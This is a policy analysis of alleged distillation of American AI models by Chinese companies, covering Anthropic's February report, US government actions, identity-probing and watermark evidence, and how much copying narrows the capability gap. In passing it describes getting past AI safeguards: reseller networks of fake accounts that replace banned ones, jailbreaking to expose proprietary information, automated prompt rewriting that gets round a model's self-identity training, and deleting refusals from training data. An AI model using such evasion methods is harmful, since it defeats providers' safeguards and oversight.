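Suspicions that DeepSeek copied American models predate the PLA's interest in the company. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

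OpenAI made the charge formally on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House select committee on China. The company wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation", and that they had also got round its restrictions by using third-party routers, services that pass on a request and hide where it came from. These passages, which Just Security quotes, describe how DeepSeek gained access, but they don't establish how many answers it collected or how much those answers improved its models.

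### Anthropic's report of 23 February

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
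| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image recognition, use of tools and computers | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, infrastructure and a match with its product plans |

The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, which run large networks of fake accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

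In some requests, DeepSeek went beyond ordinary distillation and had Claude mark answers against a written scheme. A developer can use such marks as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its own model writes several answers to a question, Claude marks them, and training makes the answers with higher marks more likely. This method is useful for essays, advice and other tasks that have no answer key.

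Other requests gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind it. This produces chains of thought for training, although they are plausible reconstructions that may differ from how the answer was reached. DeepSeek also had Claude find harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

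Anthropic can see payments, timing and network addresses, so it is well placed to know who sent the requests. Its evidence against MiniMax seems the strongest. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Thousands of unconnected customers would be unlikely to switch that fast, even to a new model.

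The totals are less certain. The resellers mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, so the count depends on how well Anthropic separated them. Some of the requests may also have been for testing or everyday programming. Outsiders can't check either point without Anthropic's logs.

The report also doesn't measure what the companies gained. DeepSeek, the company that PLA notices mention most, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges are under a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train the small R1 models. That could still be enough to change how a model answers, since Vicuna became a usable chatbot after training on 70,000 conversations. But Anthropic writes that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported chip export controls,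 which it also argues for in the report, so this judgement needs better support than a count of requests.

### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

Congress and the White House both acted in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, along with bills on chips and the machines that make them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the act would work:

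1. Within 180 days, the government would determine which foreign organisations had extracted abilities from American models and who had supplied the false accounts.
2. It would publish their names in a list of "attackers", report to Congress and update the findings every year for three years.
3. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.
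4. The president could freeze their property in the United States, but would not have to.

The bill still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate, and the president's signature.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum to government departments that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. According to Asia Times, he described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to expose proprietary information. He wrote that the administration would share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and consider ways to punish those responsible.

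Kratsios's description of the accounts closely resembles Anthropic's report from two months earlier. The government may have had separate intelligence, but the memo may also partly repeat what the companies told officials, so it should not count as full independent confirmation.

Kratsios accepted that distillation has legitimate uses and that copies do not match the full performance of the original. He also argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

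The next day the State Department sent its diplomats a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told them to raise the matter with foreign governments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Quartz (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. The company promised to publish the weights on 27 July.

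American officials reacted within a week. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them". On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name in a post on X. He wrote that the company had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale, and that the platform could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He said Moonshot had used it on Fable, which was Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

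Moonshot did not respond to Reuters's request for comment. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic* reports a post in which a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, denied the accusation. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which he joked would be a Guinness world record.

Xia's dates are wrong. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3's release. That is still very little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, so Xia is probably right that Moonshot didn't build K3 out of Fable's answers. But his argument doesn't rule out that Moonshot used them to fine-tune a nearly finished model, since a company can collect answers and do that in a few weeks. It also doesn't apply to the 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models that Anthropic had reported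 in February.

Kratsios made the accusation in a post, without publishing logs or test results. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who pointed out this lack of evidence, and some who drew attention to K3's technical innovations. Publishing the model's weights would not settle the dispute, because they contain no record of where its training examples came from.

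Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under the American export ban, and of using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026). If Kratsios is right, the chips would explain some of K3's quality, and Fable would explain less of it.

American and Chinese officials also discussed copying in private that month. At meetings in Chengdu, the US Commerce Department warned Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It was open to acting against actual theft but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters.

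### The September advisory and the November investigation

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued their joint advisory, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

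The agencies also wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop, they based this on the scale of the campaigns, which ran to billions of tokens. That is consistent with Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges, which would come to 16 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens each. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, but they could have spent heavily on them and gained only a little. In an earlier article on the April measures, Just Security supported sanctions but acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory.

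On 17 November, Reuters published an investigation that added evidence from the Chinese side. Its reporters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

The most useful finding for the military question comes from Alibaba, whose researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained small Qwen models on them. A company's own account of its training is much better evidence than an opponent's accusation, but this paper covers only small models and foreign languages.

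In another paper, from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because a team could keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it many times.

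The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry. They do not tell companies to distil American models. This is some evidence that Beijing approves of the technique, but not that it directs the copying.

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two other sources, who know how Chinese developers work, said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

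### Models that call themselves Claude

Some of the technical evidence comes from the models themselves. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Sunbowen Lee and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tried to measure how much various models were derived from other models. Cheung relies on this study to claim that many Chinese models come partly from Western ones.

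Lee and colleagues used two tests. One compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's in style, structure and content. The other, which Cheung cites, was about identity:

1. The researchers asked a model about itself, for example who had made it.
2. A program rewrote the prompt again and again to find versions that got round the model's training to give its own name.
3. The researchers counted the answers that contradicted the known facts about the model.

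Qwen-Max called itself "Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic", and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These two models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus scored at or near the top of the suspicion scale.

Distillation could produce such answers. If a developer asks Claude a million questions, some replies will probably mention Claude's name, and a student model trained on them may repeat it. But a model can also learn to give such answers without distillation. The internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and some of it ended up in DeepSeek's training data. A model also learns from ordinary articles that an AI assistant is usually ChatGPT, so that is a natural guess when a strange prompt disrupts its normal behaviour.

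The search for successful prompts makes rare answers look more common than they are. Suppose a model names the wrong maker in only 1 percent of its replies. The chance of getting at least one such reply in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63 percent. A striking quotation therefore shows that a model can give the answer, while the rate across many prompts is more informative.

Two other results in the study complicate the simple reading. Base models generally scored higher than finished assistants. Developers usually add a teacher model's answers when they turn a base model into an assistant, so this suggests that much of the confusion comes from web text, though developers can also use synthetic text to train the base model. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was one of the few models that showed little sign of distillation.

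A low score does not prove that a company didn't copy, either, because a company that wants to hide copying can delete every sentence containing "Claude" or "Anthropic" before training. The test is therefore most likely to flag companies that copied openly or carelessly, or that cleaned their web data badly.

The answer from Qwen-Max is probably more suspicious than the one from DeepSeek-V3. ChatGPT had been famous for two years by then and Claude was much less well known, so a model was less likely to pick up Claude's name by accident. But one stray sentence doesn't show how many of Claude's answers Alibaba used, or whether they made Qwen better at anything.

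### What a watermark could prove

On 21 July Bessent also said that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. The identity study does not corroborate this, although Cheung writes that it does. Lee and colleagues asked models who they were and did not look for watermarks.

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours one half, which researchers call green. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green words $g$ in a text of $n$ words and calculate

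$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

which measures how far the count is from the half that one would expect by chance. In 10,000 words, chance would give about 5,000 green ones. A count of 5,200 gives a $z$ of 4, and a result that high would occur by accident only about once in 30,000 texts.

A student model can inherit a watermark's pattern from its training text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), which Cheung cites, Tom Sander and colleagues trained models on watermarked text and could still detect the pattern when only 5 percent of the training text carried it. A test of this kind would be much better evidence of copying than a model's claim to be Claude, because text is very unlikely to match a secret key's pattern by chance.

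A positive result would still not show how the text reached the Chinese company, which might have got enough watermarked answers from a public dataset or the web. The method also works only if the American company had watermarked its model's answers. Google has published such a system and used it in Gemini, but that does not show whether answers from Claude or GPT are watermarked.

In Cheung's account, Bessent did not name a Chinese or American model, or give a method or error rate. He may have been describing results from a proper test, or using "watermark" loosely to mean telltale phrases or chatbots that misidentify themselves. The government could resolve this by publishing the test results without revealing the watermark key.

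### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials rejected the charge against Moonshot within two days and insisted that the country's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest official answer on 27 July, when its spokesperson responded to a question about American threats of investigations and sanctions, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

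The ministry called the American position unfounded, a double standard and typical "AI hegemonism", according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Hegemonism is Beijing's usual word for a great power's abuse of its dominance. The ministry said that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, so Washington was contradicting itself. It promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. The Foreign Ministry objected to politicising technology.

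Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had already made a longer version of this argument in May. It argues that American companies are protecting their investments and have presented a normal technique as a security threat to get the government's help. Training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars, so a cheap way to acquire similar abilities reduces the return on that money.

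The Fudan analysis gives several examples of a double standard. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were trained on output from OpenAI's models, and nobody accused their developers of theft. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading about seven million pirated books for training. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor released Composer 2, a model that a developer found from an internal label was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's co-founder then admitted it.

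The books are the strongest example. A company that trained on other people's work without asking is in a poor position to complain about the same treatment, although this does not make the complaint false. Alpaca and Vicuna are less similar, because American academics made them openly and did not need thousands of false accounts. Cursor built Composer 2 on K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published for others to build on, so it isn't a case of distillation, even if Cursor was slow to give credit.

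Fudan's technical argument is that distillation can't transfer a model's design. DeepSeek developed its own ways of reducing the memory and computing that a model needs, and it could not have got them by questioning Claude. This is right, and it is a good answer to the claim that Chinese models are simply copies. But Anthropic's complaint is about reasoning, coding and tool use. These do show in a model's answers, so a company with an original design can still train its model on another model's solutions.

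The analysis also cites the popularity of Chinese models such as Qwen, which has more than 113,000 adaptations. This popularity shows that developers find the models useful and cheap, but it is not evidence of how the companies trained them.

Unlike the officials, Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, argues that American bans on distillation are practically unenforceable, according to Cheung. Han reviewed the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does, and distillation copies what a model does. Han proposes that Beijing create a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners refused. Han justifies the licence as a way to oppose AI hegemony and "malicious monopolies".

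Governments use compulsory licences mainly for patents, for instance to let a factory make a medicine without the inventor's consent. The factory can work from the published patent, whereas a company distilling a model needs continued access to that model. A Chinese law could protect Moonshot from a lawsuit in China, but it could not force Anthropic to give Moonshot an account. The proposal is one scholar's view, not government policy. Still, it fits poorly with the official position, because a licence to distil foreign models would have little point if Chinese companies had nothing to gain from them.

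American lawyers are also unsure how the law applies. In its case for sanctions, Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. It says a charge of unauthorised access might fit better, because the companies used false credentials, but that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce. Partly for this reason, it recommends export restrictions and sanctions, which don't require a conviction.

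### From the companies to the PLA

Cheung writes that the military and the police are using Chinese models built partly by distilling Western ones. There is evidence that companies copied Western models and separate evidence that PLA units want those companies' models, but the connection between the two is mostly inferred.

The connection is weak for DeepSeek's early models. The PLA began requesting them in February 2025, so the abilities it wanted were those of V3 and R1. Anthropic's report does not date DeepSeek's requests to Claude. Microsoft's 2024 observations are the only evidence clearly from the right period, and they concern people with merely alleged links to DeepSeek.

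Kimi K3 also explains little about what the PLA has asked for so far. The PLA plan that specified Kimi dates from May 2026, two months before K3 came out, so the version the planners knew cannot have contained whatever Moonshot took from Fable. The planners may have switched to K3 later, since a published model is easy to replace with its successor.

The PLA unit's May plan most closely matches MiniMax's copying, because the plan was for software development and MiniMax had targeted coding in its 13 million exchanges with Claude. If the unit installed the model that MiniMax was training during that campaign, its programmers may now have a tool that learned partly from Claude. But the plan is a request, and the House committees' account of it names only model families, so it is not known which version the unit wanted or whether it received one.

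The 2025 paper shows that some of Alibaba's small Qwen models learned from GPT-4 in foreign languages. PLA units want to use language models for translation, among other tasks, so this ability could be useful to them, but nobody has shown that a unit uses those particular models.

Separately from the copying dispute, US officials have said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations. In December 2025, members of Congress asked the Pentagon to designate DeepSeek a Chinese military company. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The evidence behind official judgements like these is often secret.

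The PLA can use a company's models without the company's willing support, though, as Meta's experience with ChatBIT showed. Moonshot may not know which military networks run Kimi. A company's denial that it works with the PLA therefore would not show that the PLA isn't using its models.

Anthropic writes that foreign laboratories "can then feed" copied abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, but gives no example of this happening. To prove that it had happened, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the American models' answers and compare the two versions on a military task, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do that.

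## How far copying narrows the gap, and what follows for strategy

Outsiders can't run that comparison, so they can only estimate how much copying contributes. Their estimates also depend on whether they mean the gap in companies' released models, their unreleased models, the computing power they can use, or the AI systems that the two armed forces have in service.

### Measures of the gap

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between released models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By December, the leading model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points.

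When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out. This kind of lag grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something new, so its size depends heavily on when it is measured. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

Other groups have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models directly on an index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for open-weight models from any country. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can finish. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 public and private benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading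 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 |
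| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | The same on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is roughly a comparison of China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese, although some Chinese companies also keep their best models closed.

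Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a public benchmark, but they can't easily do so for a private one they have never seen. Military tasks are like private benchmarks in this respect, so the gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks may be a better guide than the three-month gap on public ones to how far a Chinese model would trail American models on a PLA problem.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent early in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The scores don't show how long China would need to close the gap, since 2.3 points could take a week or a year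 to make up. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Cyberattack skill is the tested ability closest to military use, and the gap there varies widely by model. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was about as good at attacking three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

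All these measures leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outsiders can't directly measure the gap to unreleased models because it depends on how long a company holds a finished model back, which the company may never disclose.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. By these figures, the American advantage is between five and seven to one. The figures may understate what Chinese companies can use, because smuggled chips are hard to count and data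 centres they rent in Malaysia are counted as Malaysian capacity.

None of these tests covers AI in military service, but procurement gives a rough clue. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026, while most of the PLA's AI requests in 2023 and 2024 were for small experiments and prototypes. The United States therefore seems to be ahead in putting AI into service. However, the evidence for the two countries comes from different years and leaves out the PLA's secret projects, so nobody can use it to estimate any lead in months.

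### Style is easier to copy than ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of copying, with a discouraging result. The researchers trained open models to imitate ChatGPT. The largest was LLaMA-13B, the model on which ChatBIT was built. They used conversations and answers that ChatGPT users had already posted online as training data, so they did not have to query OpenAI.

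In a blind comparison, about 70 people rated roughly 70 percent of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the copies were less accurate than the LLaMA models they had started from on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

The team also tried a narrower approach. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same models on those alone. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model got right.

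| Model | Before copying | After copying ChatGPT broadly | After copying this one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Broad copying widened the gap with ChatGPT, but copying a single task closed 36 percent of the gap for the smaller model and 64 percent for the larger one.

The broad copies did learn ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training in 81 percent. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. Judges who didn't know the subject therefore mistook confident wrong answers for good ones. An officer who asks a copied model about an unfamiliar weapon could make the same mistake.

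Gudibande and colleagues attribute the result to how language models learn. A model acquires most of its knowledge in its first, long training run, and their imitation data amounted to roughly a thousandth of the data used in that run. Brief further training mainly changes how the model presents knowledge it already has. If the copied answers contain facts the model never learned, it may even learn to guess. They conclude that a better base model helps far more than extra imitation data.

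This fits the Chinese military cases quite well. The Notre Dame method that Unit 96941 apparently followed copied one narrow skill and came close to GPT-3.5, while the Xidian student models were tiny and stayed poor at arithmetic. A model can do well on word scores like ChatBIT's by sounding right.

But the study is from 2023 and tested small models and simple methods, so it would be a mistake to apply its title to the large Chinese companies of 2026. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that a developer could use the stronger model to mark answers for reinforcement learning, which is what Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of doing. They also thought imitation was very effective for anyone who already had a strong base model, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all have.

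### Estimates of what distillation contributes

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) has the most careful estimate. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and the essay examines whether distillation could make up for such a disadvantage.

How much distillation helps depends on the subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the resulting models matched much larger ones on a mathematics test, equivalent to a saving in computing power of "multiple orders of magnitude" (hundreds of times or more). On graduate-level science questions, the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model from outside China, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, and distillation was one part of its training. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the computing power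 needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

If copying let the follower get four times as much out of each chip, for example, a tenfold disadvantage in chips would effectively shrink to two and a half times. The gap would narrow this much only if the leader didn't get the same benefit, but American companies also distil their own large models into small ones. The follower still gains more, because only the follower can learn from a model better than its own.

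Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. Part of the saving may come from training for particular tests, and small distilled models tend to do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. To build strong reasoning in many settings, a company also needs its own reinforcement learning, which the teacher model's answers can't replace.

Distilling a model may take surprisingly little copying. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. That would be around 7,700 tokens for each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, which is plausible if Claude was reading and writing long programs.

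Other judgements are vaguer. The technology investor Sequoia Capital argues that distillation shortens the last and most expensive stretch from a strong base model to a nearly leading one, but that it does not explain all of China's lead in open models. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security. The US official who told Reuters in November that distillation was the main reason went further than either.

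Calling distillation "part of the reason" the gap has narrowed seems right. Distillation alone can't explain why the follower has a strong base model, and Chinese companies also learn from American ones without collecting their models' answers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Knowing that something is possible helps a lot, and blocking accounts doesn't remove that knowledge.

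### How the leader's release dates affect the lag

A company cannot distil another company's model until it can send that model questions. The following example, which uses invented dates, shows why this matters.

| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Finishes a new model and keeps it private | Knows nothing about it |
| 1 May | Releases the model | Starts to collect its answers |
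| 1 August | Has been working on newer models for seven months | Releases a model that is equally good |

On 1 August a newspaper could correctly report that the follower is three months behind, because the leader released the model three months earlier. But the leader had this ability on 1 January, so the follower is seven months behind the leader's best model. Public rankings don't show the four months for which the leader held the model back.

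It might seem that the leader could make the lag as long as it likes by waiting longer. It can't, because the follower also does research of its own. Let $h$ be the time the leader holds the model back, $c$ the time the follower needs to copy it after release, and $s$ the time the follower would need to reach the same level without copying, counted from the day the leader finished. Then

$$\text{lag} = \min(h + c,\; s)$$

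If copying a released model takes three months ($c$) and matching it independently takes nine ($s$), delaying release by four months gives a lag of seven months. A six-month delay gives a lag of nine, and so does a delay of a year, because the follower matches the model on its own after nine months. The United States can therefore gain less by holding models back as Chinese laboratories get better at original research.

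The formula leaves out two advantages the leader has. Rivals get no hint of what is possible from a secret model, so $s$ may be longer than after a public announcement. The leader can also use the private model to speed up its own research. Epoch AI thought in April that this speed-up was noticeable but small, and expected it to grow within a few years.

### What copying offers China

Copying appeals to Chinese companies because it lets them avoid many of the failed experiments that a leader has to pay for, and each new American model gives them more to learn from. The resulting models are also cheap to run. In AISI's cyber tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

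The PLA has another reason to accept models weaker than the best American ones. Many of its tasks are narrow, such as sorting reports or describing code, and copying works best on narrow tasks. A unit that needs a translation model on a closed network gains little from one that can also prove theorems.

Armed forces are also slow to adopt new software. Suppose a PLA unit needs nine months to test and install a model that was three months behind American models when it came out. By the time soldiers use it, it is a year behind. If copying had removed the three-month gap, the model would still be nine months behind. These numbers are also illustrative, but they suggest that the PLA could gain more from faster procurement than from better distillation.

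The main argument against copying is that it makes a country dependent on those it copies. Of the methods Epoch AI examined, only original research could put a follower ahead of the leader. American companies also set the timetable for a country that relies on copying, and they may stop releasing their best models just when it needs them.

Some people in China's AI industry doubt that the gap is closing. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, said the truth may be that "the gap is actually widening", in remarks that Epoch AI quoted in April. Zhipu has since released a model that comes close to the leading models at cyberattacks, so he may have been too pessimistic, or arguing for more chips.

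Copying also does little about the shortage of military data, the obstacle that Gao and colleagues put first in 2024.

Gudibande and colleagues note that a copy also takes on the weaknesses and biases of its teacher. If a Chinese targeting assistant had learned from Claude, an American team might be able to look for the assistant's weaknesses by testing Claude. This is speculation, and further training on Chinese data would change the assistant, but a military planner would have to consider the possibility.

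American officials and companies warn that copies lose the original model's safeguards. In the 2023 experiment, however, the copies became less toxic as they learned from ChatGPT, because they also learned to decline some requests. Both outcomes are possible because a copy will learn to refuse if its training answers include refusals, but a developer who doesn't want those refusals can delete them.

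### Account checks and sanctions

American companies already try to keep Chinese users out. Anthropic looks for patterns in its traffic that suggest distillation, verifies customers more strictly where false accounts are common, and is working on ways to make its answers less useful for training. OpenAI has asked the government to share intelligence and help develop common defences. These measures target the people doing the copying and leave most researchers and customers alone.

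Measures against copying also affect honest customers, who face more identity checks and occasionally have their accounts wrongly closed. If Anthropic makes its answers less informative, these customers also get a slightly worse product.

The checks would have to be nearly perfect to prevent distillation. If MiniMax really collected 100 billion tokens and 4 billion are enough to distil a strong reasoning model, Anthropic could have blocked 96 percent of the traffic and still let enough through. A broad set of coding skills may need more than 4 billion, but MiniMax would have collected 25 times that amount. Just Security describes such defences as mere triage, because resellers replace closed accounts within hours and the companies behind them face no penalty.

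Its remedy is to punish the companies, in three steps:

1. The Commerce Department puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with a presumption that it will refuse export licences.
2. The president declares a national emergency over the copying of frontier models. American cloud companies may then no longer rent the three companies computing power for training, and the Treasury can sanction individual engineers and the resellers of false accounts.
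3. If the copying continues, the government blocks the companies' property and threatens foreign firms that help them.

At each step the US government would tell the companies what they must do to have the measures lifted. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, would go further and have Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms.

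China could respond with export controls on rare earths, and the United States has almost no capacity to separate the heavy ones. Just Security accepts this risk and concedes that Chinese companies on the Entity List have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive but not to stop it when a state backs it. Slowing distillation would still be useful, since most of these policies could achieve a delay of a few months at most.

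### Chip controls

Supporters of chip controls want to limit China's access to advanced chips, which copying can't supply. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified that China's lack of these chips was the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States. Anthropic and the Georgetown analysts McFaul and Bresnick also favour limits. Epoch AI's analysis supports their position, because it found that computing power is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Running a model after it has been trained also requires chips.

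Export controls cost American chip makers sales and give Chinese ones a protected market, which is one reason the policy keeps changing. In January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to commercial buyers in China, and in November it tightened the rules on data centres in other countries.

Bloomberg reports that China's recent progress has led some people to doubt that the controls work. According to 凤凰网's summary of the story, China has progressed partly because its researchers can adapt their models to domestic chips. This progress doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up by now without them.

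A better objection to chip controls is that they leak. A senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Other companies have carried their training data to Southeast Asia and used data centres there. Even so, smuggling tens of thousands of chips is much harder than opening tens of thousands of accounts. Of the measures meant to deny China access to technology, chip controls seem the most likely to have a lasting effect.

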